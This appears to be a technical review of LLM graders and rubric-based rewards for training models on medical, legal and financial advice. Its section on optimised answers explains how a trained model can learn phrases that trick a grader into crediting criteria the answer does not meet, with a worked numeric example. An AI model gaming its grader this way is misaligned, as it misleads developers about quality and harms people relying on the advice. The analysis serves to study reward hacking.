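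Philipp and colleagues found that four of the five models that graded their own answers marked them 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points higher than graders from other families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers 4.4 points lower. The comparison doesn't subtract a grader's general leniency, which weakens the evidence of self-preference, because a model that marks all answers generously would also seem to favour its own.

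Seven of the nine graders also abstained on no more than 0.51 percent of answers, and the two that agreed best with physicians never abstained. The median physician abstained on 2.7 percent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 percent of answers to the hardest. A training pipeline that uses one of these seven graders therefore gets a definite verdict on almost every answer, with no sign of which answers a physician would have declined to judge.

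### Opposite conclusions from South Africa and Rwanda

Two studies of graders in African healthcare reached very different conclusions, although they used some of the same models.

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) is the study with results favourable to LLM graders. For each of 300 cases from South African public hospitals, a panel of two specialists agreed on its own diagnosis before scoring those made by language models and ward doctors. The panels scored 330 diagnoses in total, giving marks from 1 to 5 for the diagnosis, the list of alternative diagnoses, the clinical reasoning and patient safety. A jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored the same diagnoses, and the researchers averaged the three models' marks. Second panels of specialists rescored 30 of the diagnoses to show how well human experts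 agree.

The jury was stricter than the human panels. Its members' average marks ranged from 2.5 to 3.3, compared with 3.0 to 3.7 for the panels, and they seldom gave a 5. But they ranked the diagnoses in roughly the same order as the first panels. After a statistical correction for strictness, the jury matched or outperformed the second panels on every measure. Rouillard and colleagues conclude that a calibrated jury is a trustworthy proxy for expert clinicians in tests of medical AI.

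They also counted severe errors, cases in which the first panel considered a diagnosis dangerous and another rater gave it a safety mark at least 3 points higher. The rate was 4.2 percent for the jury and 16.7 percent for the second panels. The human figure is very uncertain because the second panels saw only 30 diagnoses, not all of them dangerous, and 16.7 percent could be a single error in six. In eight cases at least one jury member made a severe error, and in five of these a majority did, so averaging the marks gave little protection.

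*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July, is unfavourable to LLM graders. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote the questions, and five language models and local clinicians answered them. Six other Rwandan clinicians marked the answers to 524 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two clinicians marked each answer independently, then discussed it until their marks were within one point of each other. Five LLM graders, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, received the same rubric and four examples of human marks.

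Williams and colleagues called a grader equivalent to clinicians on a criterion if there was a 95 percent probability that its average mark was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 passed on 4 of the 11 criteria, and the best weighted combination of graders passed on 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on 8 criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on 8.

Every grader failed on demographic bias, giving virtually all answers a perfect mark even though the clinicians saw some potential for bias. All the graders except GPT-5 were also far too lenient on irrelevant content. Several favoured long answers despite instructions not to. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher mark rose by a factor of 1.2 for clinicians, 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most graders agreed less with the clinicians on answers in Kinyarwanda than on answers in English.

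The results conflict partly because the teams measured success differently. The Rwandan equivalence test compares average marks, so it mainly detects graders that are too strict or too lenient. The South African jury also had this problem, and its favourable result on the level of its marks came after the team corrected for it. Williams and colleagues made no such correction. They also did not test whether another clinician would pass their equivalence test, so a clinician might score well below 11 out of 11.

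The graders look worse when individual marks are compared. In Rwanda, the average kappa (a version that penalises larger gaps more heavily) was 0.53 between two graders, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a grader and a clinician. The clinicians' discussions will have raised their agreement with one another, but the graders still agreed far more with each other than with the clinicians.

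The tasks also differed. In South Africa, the graders received the panel's own diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer, so they mostly had to judge how closely two texts matched. In Rwanda, they had no reference answer, so scoring required knowledge of local guidelines and of what a rural health worker can actually do.

LLM graders agree most closely with clinicians when someone has already made the difficult judgments, such as how to define the categories. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four defined categories. It agreed with physicians 93.1 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. On broad scales, even clinicians often disagree with each other. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested a general rubric for health content. According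 to Yesil's summary, *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (2026), pairs of clinicians chose the same mark on its four-point scales only 30.8 to 53.4 percent of the time. Merging the marks into broader categories raised agreement to between 59.3 and 79.6 percent.

These results favour rubrics with specific yes-or-no criteria, such as HealthBench's, over general marks for qualities like completeness. Williams and colleagues suggest this difference may explain why their graders did much worse than GPT-4.1 did on HealthBench. But a grader using specific criteria would catch demographic bias only if one of them mentioned it.

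### How calibration works and what it cannot fix

To calibrate a grader, a developer needs a sample of answers that both the grader and clinicians have scored. Rouillard and colleagues used their 330 diagnoses and a method called isotonic regression:

1. Group the answers by the grader's mark, and find the clinicians' average mark for each group.
2. If a higher grader mark has a lower clinician average than the mark below it, merge the two groups. The resulting curve can stay flat or rise but never falls.
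3. Replace each new grader mark with the value on the curve.

For instance, if the panels gave an average of 2.8 to the diagnoses that a grader marked 2, a new 2 from that grader would become 2.8. The team fitted a separate curve for each of the three models and each of the four kinds of mark. To check that the curves worked on new cases, they repeatedly fitted them on four fifths of the sample and tested them on the rest. The gap in average marks and the typical size of the errors both shrank.

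The correlation between the jury's ranking and the panels' stayed about the same after calibration, as expected, because a curve that never falls can't reverse the order of two answers. If a grader prefers a long, vague answer to a short, correct one, the vague answer will still score higher after calibration, or at best tie.

Calibration makes a grader's reported scores easier to interpret, but it is of limited use in training because it mostly corrects the absolute level of the rewards, which GRPO ignores. A grader that is uniformly half a point too strict produces the same updates as one with the right average. Calibrating each criterion separately could change the order of the total scores, but it would require clinicians' verdicts on every criterion, and most rubrics used for training contain criteria written for a single question.

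Corrections don't transfer well between tasks either. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too strict in South Africa and far too lenient in Rwanda, so a correction curve fitted on the South African task would have made its marks on the Rwandan task worse. The direction of the error can also differ within one benchmark. In *MeditronFO*'s tests on HealthBench, Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a specific conversation and stricter on the consensus criteria. The team concluded that no single constant could correct for this difference and compared models only when the same grader had scored them.

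Calibration can't fix some grader faults. For example, if a grader gives every answer full marks for avoiding demographic bias, the best possible calibration curve replaces all those marks with the clinicians' average. The average score is then right, but the grader still can't distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones.

### Ordinary answers and optimised answers

None of the tests described here used answers that had been optimised against the grader. MedQADE's answers came from five general-purpose models, and those in the Rwanda test came from language models and clinicians. Zheng and colleagues discarded any case on which leading models scored 50 percent or more, so their physicians probably saw few answers that met most of the 30 criteria. Training shifts a model's answers towards whatever the grader rewards, and so away from the kinds of answers used in these tests.

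A grader's error rate can change as a result. Suppose a grader credits 95 percent of the criteria that an answer meets and wrongly credits 20 percent of those it doesn't. On answers that meet half of their criteria, it agrees with clinicians 87.5 percent of the time, about as often as the best grader in MedQADE. If the criteria have equal weights, the average score it gives these answers is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.575.

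After training, the average score is 0.80. If the grader's error rates have stayed the same, the model now meets 80 percent of the criteria, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80. But the model may instead have learned phrases that make the grader give credit for criteria its answers don't meet. If it still meets only half of the criteria and the false-positive rate has risen from 20 to 65 percent, the score is also 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80. These two cases can't be told apart using the original agreement of 87.5 percent or a calibration curve fitted on the original answers.

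Training tends to find errors of this kind because it reinforces whatever earned a higher reward. Random errors partly cancel out over many answers, but errors linked to a feature of the answer, such as extra length, all push in the same direction. Graders' errors are likely to be of this second kind because graders are very consistent. In the Rwanda study, repeated runs of the same grader agreed at an average kappa of 0.90. This consistency helps in a benchmark, but in training it means that a trick that raises the reward once will usually raise it again.

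*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Kocaman is concerned about benchmarks whose questions leak into training data, but a grader's score becomes a target more directly when it is the reward. High agreement on ordinary answers is still useful, since a grader that fails on those is unlikely to do well on harder ones. Testing whether the agreement holds after training would require comparing the grader's verdicts with clinicians' on the trained model's own answers, criterion by criterion.

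## What has been shown for legal and financial advice?

Developers have trained models on rubric scores in finance and in law, and these models improved on the developers' own tests. But the evidence is much more limited than in medicine. None of the main results comes from lawyers or financial experts reading a trained model's answers. Most of the legal studies train models to predict court decisions, which is only part of advising a client. In one test, graders agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with one another, but in another they did clearly less well. Both tests were small. The first covered 101 questions, compared with 29,511 cases in OpenAI's data for checking HealthBench's grader.

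### Training a model to advise businesses

A detailed study of financial advice comes from Intuit, which makes accounting software. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to advise businesses on raising their gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what they sell). The model takes a summary of a company's accounts, including its expenses, suppliers, product lines and recent trends, and returns one recommendation, the reasoning behind it and an estimate of its effect.

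The team could have trained the model to imitate past business decisions. They decided against it because owners make decisions with limited information and under constraints, so their choices are often not the best ones. Instead, the model wrote 12 recommendations per business, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded each one on eleven yes-or-no criteria:

| Aspect | What the grader checks |
|---|---|
| Safety | Following the advice would not significantly harm the business |
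| Specificity | Cites a number from the accounts; names a specific supplier, account or line item |
| Actionability | The business can act at once, without further analysis |
| Grounding | Every stated fact comes from the accounts |
| Reasoning | Finds a pattern that isn't obvious; acknowledges the main risk |
| Impact | Quantifies the expected effect; bases the estimate on the accounts; gets its direction right |
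| Relevance | Targets something that can materially change gross profit |

Every business gets the same rubric, so nobody has to write a new one for each case. But none of its criteria measure whether a different recommendation would have been better.

The safety criterion works as a gate. If the grader finds that the advice would cause significant harm, the other ten criteria count for nothing. The reward is

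$$R = s \cdot \frac{q}{10} - p$$

where $s$ is 1 for safe advice and 0 for unsafe advice, $q$ is the number of other criteria met, and $p$ is a penalty for long reasoning.

Suppose the model writes four recommendations for a shop. Three are safe and meet 10, 9 and 8 of the ten quality criteria. The fourth meets all ten, but it tells the owner to spend all the shop's cash on a year's stock at a bulk discount, which might leave the shop unable to pay its rent. The table compares the gate with ordinary additive scoring, which treats safety as an eleventh criterion of equal weight. The table leaves out the length penalty.

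| Recommendation | Quality criteria met | Additive reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 1.00 | +1.41 | 1.0 | +0.82 |
| Safe | 9 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.57 |
| Safe | 8 | 0.82 | −1.41 | 0.8 | +0.32 |
| Unsafe | 10 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.70 |

With additive scoring, training discourages a safe but less polished recommendation and does not discourage the dangerous one. Adding the gate means that training discourages only the dangerous one. A gate would also have changed the score in the chest-pain example, where an answer that failed to send the man to hospital still received half the maximum reward.

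However, the gate relies on a single verdict, so harmful advice can still earn full marks if the grader misses the harm. Ben Shoham and colleagues don't report how often the safety verdicts are right, and they didn't train a comparison model without the gate.

A length penalty is zero up to a certain amount of reasoning, then rises steadily to a maximum of 0.2. In early runs without it, the model's reasoning grew until its output no longer had a readable format. Recommendations that a program cannot parse get a fixed reward of −0.5. The team also penalised drift from the original model, which they found necessary to keep training stable.

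After training, the model met an average of 9.51 of the ten quality criteria, up from 8.46, with unsafe recommendations counted as zero. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 9.37. The grader used for these scores had also supplied the training rewards, so Ben Shoham and colleagues treat this result only as evidence that training achieved its objective.

### A test based on business outcomes

To find out whether the advice itself had improved, the team estimated what happens to businesses that take the recommended kind of action. The quantity they estimated is the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the average effect of an action on businesses in similar circumstances. The test has four steps:

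1. The team takes past company records that show which action a business took, from a catalogue of 60, and how much its gross profit grew year over year.
2. One model estimates how likely each business was to take a given action. Another predicts its growth with that action and with a different one from the catalogue.
3. The team combines these estimates with the actual growth figures and averages the results over groups of businesses that were about equally likely to take the action. There are ten such groups per action, and 49 actions have enough data.
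4. A separate language model matches each new recommendation to an action in the catalogue. The recommendation then receives the average effect for that action and group.

For each past business, the third step uses this formula:

$$\phi = (\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0) + \frac{A}{\hat e}(Y - \hat\mu_1) - \frac{1-A}{1-\hat e}(Y - \hat\mu_0)$$

Here $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are the predicted growth with and without the action, $\hat e$ is the estimated probability of taking it, and $Y$ is the actual growth. $A$ is 1 if the business took the action and 0 if not. Suppose a business had a 25 percent chance of changing supplier and did so. The model predicted growth of 6 percent with the change and 4 percent without it, and actual growth was 7 percent. The estimate is 0.02 + (0.07 − 0.06)/0.25 = 0.06. The first term is the predicted benefit. The second corrects for the model's underestimate of growth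 with the change, and is multiplied by four because only one in four such businesses changes supplier. Individual estimates are very noisy, but their average is correct if either the growth model or the probability model is correct.

The ranking differs sharply from the grader's:

| Model | Rubric score (out of 10) | Estimated lift in growth | Share of advice with a negative estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
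| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 9.51 | 0.0228 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.46 | 0.0170 | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 0.0104 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.0082 | 32.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | 0.0028 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.0025 | 36.2 |

The trained model ranks first on both the rubric and estimated lift. The untrained model ranks last on the rubric but second on estimated lift, where Claude Opus 4.5, which did the grading, ranks last. Ben Shoham and colleagues conclude that the rubric rewards well-formed advice, while the lift estimate rewards actions that have tended to go with higher profits.

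The trained model's estimated lift is about twice that of the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6. It leads by 0.0124, but the untrained model already led by 0.0066, so more than half of the lead existed before training. A fairer measure of what training achieved is the rise in estimated lift from 0.0170 to 0.0228, or 34 percent.

This test doesn't use Claude's verdicts, so a model can't improve its result merely by learning phrases that Claude scores highly. That makes it stronger evidence than a second score from the same grader.

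The measure is still crude because it assesses the kind of action and ignores the details. If the catalogue has one entry for raising prices, a business gets the same estimate for raising them by 3 percent as by 40 percent. A model could also do well by recommending the same few actions to everyone, so the 34 percent gain could come from a shift towards actions with high averages, without better judgement about individual businesses.

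The records may also be misleading, because businesses that raise prices may be those with loyal customers and might have grown without the increase. The method can adjust for such differences only if they show up in the accounts. Ben Shoham and colleagues therefore describe the test as a way to rank models and don't claim that it establishes real-world impact.

They report that the trained model's confidence intervals don't overlap with any other model's. But those intervals reflect only how much the results vary when a model answers again on a new sample of businesses, and leave out uncertainty in the table of effects, which is the same for every model. The test also drops recommendations that match nothing in the catalogue, and they don't say how many each model lost this way.

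The share of advice with a negative estimate fell from 19.4 to 15.5 percent, which the team considers direct evidence that the safety gate works. The drop may have another cause, since the team trained the model on all eleven criteria at once. A negative estimate also means only that other actions tended to do better, whereas the gate is supposed to catch serious harm. The team lists evaluation by financial experts as future work.

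### A rubric from 100 expert judgments

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to train models with very little expert time. They work at the investment company Vanguard and use financial services as their motivating example, but they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite general-knowledge questions as better search queries, not to give financial advice.

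Annotators graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria: keeping the question's intent, naming the key people and things, being specific, and being well formed. A language model scored each criterion from 0 to 2, and the team combined the rubric score with a measure of whether the search found the answer.

The untrained system found the answer among its top three results for 71.9 percent of questions. Training on search results alone left this unchanged, and adding the rubric raised it to 74.0 percent. Two graders from other model families, which saw no rubric, scored answers written from the search results. The average score rose from 0.743 to 0.755 out of 1. The gain is small, but the training grader's preferences can't easily explain it.

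For finance, the study mainly offers a procedure to try. Before training, the team sensibly checks whether the rubric ranks queries in the same order as experts do. But Bansal and colleagues don't report how closely the rankings agreed, and they drew examples for the grader's instructions from the same 100 graded examples they used in the check. A pensions expert would also have to judge much more than whether a search query is clear.

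### Training on court decisions and legal writing

In law, developers can build rubrics from court judgments. Lee, On and colleagues (2025) did this with 24,406 Korean civil and administrative cases in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, creating a dataset called LEGIT. They used a language model to arrange the issues in each judgment as a tree. The plaintiff's claim is at the top, such as that an insurer must pay out after a death. The questions the claim depends on are below it, such as whether the death was an accident and whether its cause was external. Each issue comes with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion.

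A model sees only the facts and the claim, and must predict the court's order and explain its reasoning. Its score out of 10 is

$$S = 5F + 2\,\frac{n_{\text{covered}}}{N} + 3\,\frac{n_{\text{correct}}}{N}$$

where $F$ is 1 if the predicted order is right and 0 if not, and $N$ is the number of issues below the main claim. An answer that gets the order right, raises five of seven issues and decides four of them correctly scores 5 + 1.43 + 1.71 = 8.14.

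The team trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on this score. Gemma-3-27B graded the answers in training, and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the test answers. The average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of the untrained Gemma-3-27B. Rewarding only the correct order raised the score to just 4.31, and that model predicted fewer orders correctly. The rubric's credit for intermediate steps seems to have helped the model reach the right result, although the team trained each version only once.

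After training, the model raised fewer of the relevant issues. The formula doesn't directly encourage this, since raising an issue earns credit even when the conclusion is wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to leave out doubtful points because a mistake on a minor issue often spoils the conclusion above it. That could be a serious fault in advice, because a client needs to hear about a defence that might work. Giving the model relevant statutes and precedents improved the score by about 0.4 and increased the number of issues it raised.

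*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond predicting outcomes and, with the help of legal experts, divides the quality of Chinese legal answers into three parts. Style covers terminology and sentence structure, Element covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision, and Chain covers the order and soundness of the reasoning. Statistical rules score Style by comparing an answer with real judgments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, grades Element and some of Chain.

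Rubrics often gave the same score to answers of different quality, so the team used them to build pairs of better and worse answers and trained reward models on the pairs, rather than using these scores directly as the reward. After an initial round of learning from examples, they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on each reward model separately. The table also shows results for simpler rewards, such as whether the final answer was correct or how closely the text matched a reference.

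| Test | Untrained | After learning from examples | Simpler reward | Reward from rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (out of 10) | 3.08 | 7.32 | 8.43 | 8.54 |
| Element (%) | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| Chain (%) | 53.6 | 56.0 | 55.3 | 56.4 |

The Element result is the most convincing because its tests have answer keys. The tests cover the applicable statute, the charge, the length of the sentence, the analysis of a case and financial calculations. Accuracy on calculations, for example, was 89.8 percent, compared with 81.8 percent after learning from examples alone. Unlike the flat medical exam scores, this suggests a gain in competence that doesn't depend on a grader's preferences. The Chain gain of 0.4 points is too small to mean much, and a language model did the scoring. Cai and colleagues trained a different model for each part, so no single model achieved all three results. They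 also don't compare the grader's verdicts with lawyers' in their main results.

In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to score the searches a model makes before it predicts the outcome of a Chinese criminal case. They compared successful and failed attempts at the same case, turned the differences between the searches into criteria, and updated the criteria as the model improved. The resulting model averaged 61.5 across tests of statutes, charges and prison terms, a modest gain over the 59.9 from training on correct outcomes alone. These tests also have answer keys. On one of the two test sets, the model predicted only 22.1 percent of prison terms correctly.

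### Agreement with lawyers and financial experts

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) compared graders with experts in law and finance. Its benchmark contains 600 finance questions and 500 law questions, written by 182 professionals. Each has a law degree, a master's degree, a professional finance qualification or at least six years' experience. They also wrote 19,356 criteria with weights from −10 to 10, and a second expert reviewed each author's work.

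The paper's abstract highlights independent expert validation, in which experts agreed on the validity of the criteria 93.9 percent of the time. That figure is about the rubrics. It doesn't show whether a grader can apply them. To test that, the team had two experts and three graders mark the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 questions:

| Rater | Kappa with experts | Macro-F1 with experts |
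|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The two OpenAI graders agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. Agreement was higher than in medicine, where GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 on HealthBench, probably partly because PRBench's criteria are specific to each question, while the HealthBench check used 34 general ones. Akyürek and colleagues pooled finance and law, so the graders could agree with experts more in one field than in the other. As in the medical tests, no answer came from a model trained against the grader.

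The Korean results are less favourable. Lee and colleagues had seven licensed lawyers, in two independent groups, mark answers to 44 cases containing 300 issues in total. Krippendorff's alpha between the two groups' scores was 0.87. This measure of agreement also corrects for chance, and here it penalises large differences more heavily. Graders from OpenAI and Google's Gemini family agreed less closely with the lawyers, with alphas of 0.62 to 0.74. The alpha was 0.53 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.20 for Gemma-3-4B, so a small grader could be a very poor source of rewards.

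The Korean lawyers probably agreed so well because they knew the court's decision and only had to check whether an answer matched it. The graders had the decision too, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, the one whose errors the team examined, was too lenient. It accepted legal concepts that resembled the right one but differed in law. In training, that mistake would reward answers that only sound right.

Lawyers agree much less when they judge the quality of a whole answer. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a German experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an exam differed by 6.47 points on average. In the paper's own test, three reviewers marked each of 45 solutions to legal cases without knowing who had written them. GPT-5.4-mini's marks agreed with the reviewers' at a kappa of 0.60. Two of six LLM graders passed a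 statistical test for replacing a single reviewer, but that result applies to solutions written by people, and training rewards have to assess solutions written by models.

### What differs from medicine

Legal advice depends on where the client lives, because tenants' rights, for example, can differ from place to place. PRBench's questions span 114 countries and territories and 47 US jurisdictions. The questions often hint at the relevant place, which makes answers easier to grade, but real clients may not think to mention it. A criterion that states the local rule can help a grader that doesn't know it, but only if the rubric's author had the right place in mind. The gains in Korean and Chinese law may also not carry over to other legal systems.

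The law also changes. *LegalEvolver* has its model search legal databases partly because lawmakers revise provisions too often for the model to rely on what it learned in training. Reforms affect rubrics too, because a criterion based on the old rule rewards outdated advice and marks down correct answers until someone rewrites it. LEGIT takes its rubrics from past judgments, so a developer would have to find every affected case among the 24,106 in its training set. Medical guidelines change too, but a new statute can make an answer wrong from one day to the next.

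Good advice depends heavily on facts about the client that may be missing from the question. Intuit's model is given the company's accounts but not whether the owner plans to sell next year. Intuit's rubric requires advice the business can follow without further analysis, so asking for more information gets no credit on that criterion.

In *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legal experts agreed on eight standards before writing rubrics for a benchmark of Chinese legal questions. The standards cover when to ask for missing facts, how to adapt to another jurisdiction, how to handle urgent procedural risks and how to express uncertainty. The experts then wrote 12,337 criteria for 649 questions, most of which came from real requests for legal advice.

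The team paid about $154,000 for this careful annotation of 872 questions, or roughly $177 per question, and later dropped some of the questions. At that price, rubrics for a training set the size of LEGIT's would cost more than $4 million.

Finance and law have one advantage over medical chat, which is that accounts and court records show what happened later. Both the Intuit test and LEGIT rely on such records. But outcomes often come late and depend partly on luck, so a sound investment can lose money and a weak case can win before a sympathetic judge. Averaging over thousands of businesses removes much of the luck, but it can't show whether one client got good advice.

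Lee and colleagues avoided part of the problem by removing cases whose outcome depends on the judge's discretion. Their filter drops any judgment that mentions compensation for damages, shares of negligence or payments for pain and suffering. Someone injured in a car accident would want advice on these questions. Court records also leave out disputes that people settled or never took to court, although clients often ask first whether to sue at all.

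## What is lost when a rubric is coarse?

A rubric is coarse if answers of different quality often get the same score, as LexReward reports of its own rubric. When that happens, training with GRPO doesn't favor the better answer. More detailed rubrics separate more answers, and in one finance test they brought a grader's scores much closer to experts' grades. But detailed rubrics are expensive, and adding criteria doesn't always help.

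### How a rubric can be coarse

A rubric may have too few criteria, too few score levels, or criteria so broad that most answers meet them.

The number of criteria limits how many different scores are possible. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that a single yes-or-no check allows at most two rewards. Each extra criterion doubles the number of possible verdict patterns, so the four-criterion rubric for chest pain has 16 patterns, which produce 11 different scores. Extra criteria also reduce random error. If a grader's mistakes on 16 equally weighted criteria are independent, the typical error in the score is a quarter of that with one criterion. Mistakes with a common cause don't cancel out like this. Ahmadi and colleagues dropped questions with fewer than four criteria from their heart-disease training because short rubrics tend to separate answers poorly.

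The number of score levels limits how finely a grader can rate each answer or criterion. With two levels, an answer that mentions bleeding in passing gets the same credit as one that explains which symptoms to watch for. A scale from 1 to 10 has more levels, but graders often bunch their scores around a few of them.

Broad wording can make even a long rubric coarse. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model using the same generic criteria for every question, such as whether the answer is concise and contains correct information. This worked less well than training with rubrics written for each question. They attribute the difference to the generic criteria not covering what a particular question required.

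### What happens at a boundary

Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what he can take for back pain. A grader sorts answers into three levels: unsafe (reward 0), acceptable (0.5) and good (1). An unsafe answer recommends ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin. An acceptable answer avoids dangerous advice, and a good one also suggests a safer painkiller, gives a suitable dose and explains when to get help.

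Suppose also that experts could rate the same answers from 0 to 100, and that the boundaries between the levels fall at 40 and 80. The table shows four answers from early in training and four from later. The last column shows what the advantages would be if the expert rating were the reward.

| Stage | Expert rating | Three-level reward | Advantage | Advantage with expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
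| Early | 35 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.12 |
| Early | 42 | 0.5 | +0.58 | −0.70 |
| Early | 60 | 0.5 | +0.58 | +0.37 |
| Early | 78 | 0.5 | +0.58 | +1.45 |
| Later | 45 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Later | 55 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Later | 70 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.62 |
| Later | 78 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.25 |

Early in training, the three-level scale discourages the unsafe answer, which matters most. But it encourages the answer rated 42, which the expert ratings would discourage, as strongly as the one rated 78. Later in training, all four answers are graded acceptable, so the model learns nothing from them, although their expert ratings are up to 33 points apart.

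Progress resumes only if the model happens to write an answer rated 80 or higher. If one answer rated 80 appears alongside three rated 79, its advantage is +1.73 and theirs are −0.58. The one-point difference has a large effect because it crosses a boundary. Once nearly all answers are above 80, training stalls again because an answer rated 81 gets the same reward as one rated 99. This assumes the grader never puts an answer on the wrong side of a boundary, but real graders sometimes do.

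### How often verdicts tie

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) tracks the spread of scores within each group of answers instead of the average score, because the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all score the same, even if the scores are high.

Ties are especially common when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found that most groups of answers carried no useful signal under such a reward. *ARBOR* (2026) added rubric scores to this kind of reward for models that search for information, which created usable score differences in 32 to 42 percent of the tied groups. The rubric helped most where every attempt had failed, because the more promising searches could still earn credit.

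Even with a rubric, many criteria don't distinguish between answers. *RuACT* (2026) measured this while training Qwen3-4B on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions. It recorded 122,768 cases in which one criterion was applied to a group of answers to the same question. All the answers met the criterion in 35.7 percent of cases, and none did in 25.2 percent. About 61 percent of the grading therefore had no effect on which answers the training favoured, and this share barely changed during training. Giving such a criterion more weight doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to every answer's score.

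Answers that all met a criterion often differed in how well they met it. When a separate language model marked the answers on a finer scale, the marks differed in 71 percent of these cases, compared with 29 percent of cases where no answer met the criterion. The 71 percent may overstate how much detail is lost with the coarser rubric, because even slight differences counted and no expert checked the marks.

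The criteria that no answer met pose a different problem, because the model rarely does what they require unless told to. In a sample of 100 such criteria, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 1.1 to 91.3 percent when the prompt stated the criterion. Splitting these criteria into finer ones can reward partial progress but can't supply an example of the missing behaviour.

### Coarse and detailed rubrics compared

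*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy et al., 2026) tested AI agents on building financial models, the spreadsheets that analysts use to value companies or plan takeovers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results in two ways. It gave a single score from 0 to 100 based on a short guideline written by someone without financial expertise, and it also graded with rubrics written by a finance professional, which had 5 to 11 categories and up to 140 criteria.

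The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.204 with the experts' grades when it used the guideline and 0.627 when it used the expert rubrics. Squaring these figures shows that its scores could account for about 4 percent of the variation in the experts' grades with the guideline and 39 percent with the rubrics. The guideline allowed 101 different scores, so having too few levels was not its main weakness. For example, it described work scoring 60 to 79 as acceptable with "notable gaps, errors, or missing sections", which leaves the grader to decide what counts as a notable gap.

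The comparison has some weaknesses. The expert rubrics were more detailed and were written by someone who knew finance, so either difference could explain the gain. The experts also graded with these rubrics themselves, so the LLM grader had their marking scheme. They graded only ten of the 25 tasks.

The grader remained too lenient even with the detailed rubrics. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5 percent across all 25 tasks, while the experts gave it 70.9 percent on the ten they graded. Uniform leniency wouldn't affect GRPO, which depends on correctly ranking several answers to the same task. But the correlation compares work on different tasks, so it doesn't establish that the grader can rank answers this way.

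Lee and colleagues compared their issue trees for Korean court cases with a single mark from 0 to 10. They defined four points on that scale, including 7, which meant that the answer covered about half the issues and predicted the court's order correctly. For a case with seven issues, the issue-tree formula can produce 59 scores, compared with 11 on the 0-to-10 scale.

All ten graders agreed more closely with one another when they used the issue trees, even though the graders using the simpler scale could read the whole judgment. This shows that detail makes grading more consistent. It does not show that detail makes grading more accurate, because graders who agree can all be too lenient, and no lawyers used the simpler scale.

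The training results are more informative. Rewarding only a correct prediction of the court's order is as coarse as a reward can be, and it improved the model less than rewarding it with issue-tree scores did. The test used the issue-tree score, which favours the model trained on it. But that model also predicted more orders correctly, which a match between the training and test rubrics wouldn't explain.

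In medicine, the number of criteria made a modest difference. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 37.2 percent on HealthBench after training on full rubrics and 34.9 percent after training on the essential criteria alone. Removing only the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2 percent.

### The costs of detail

Detailed rubrics take longer to write and to apply. Training took Lee and colleagues 41.6 hours with issue trees and 18.6 hours with the simpler reward, on the same number of processors. In Ahmadi and colleagues' study, each training run took about 26 hours, most of it spent judging individual criteria.

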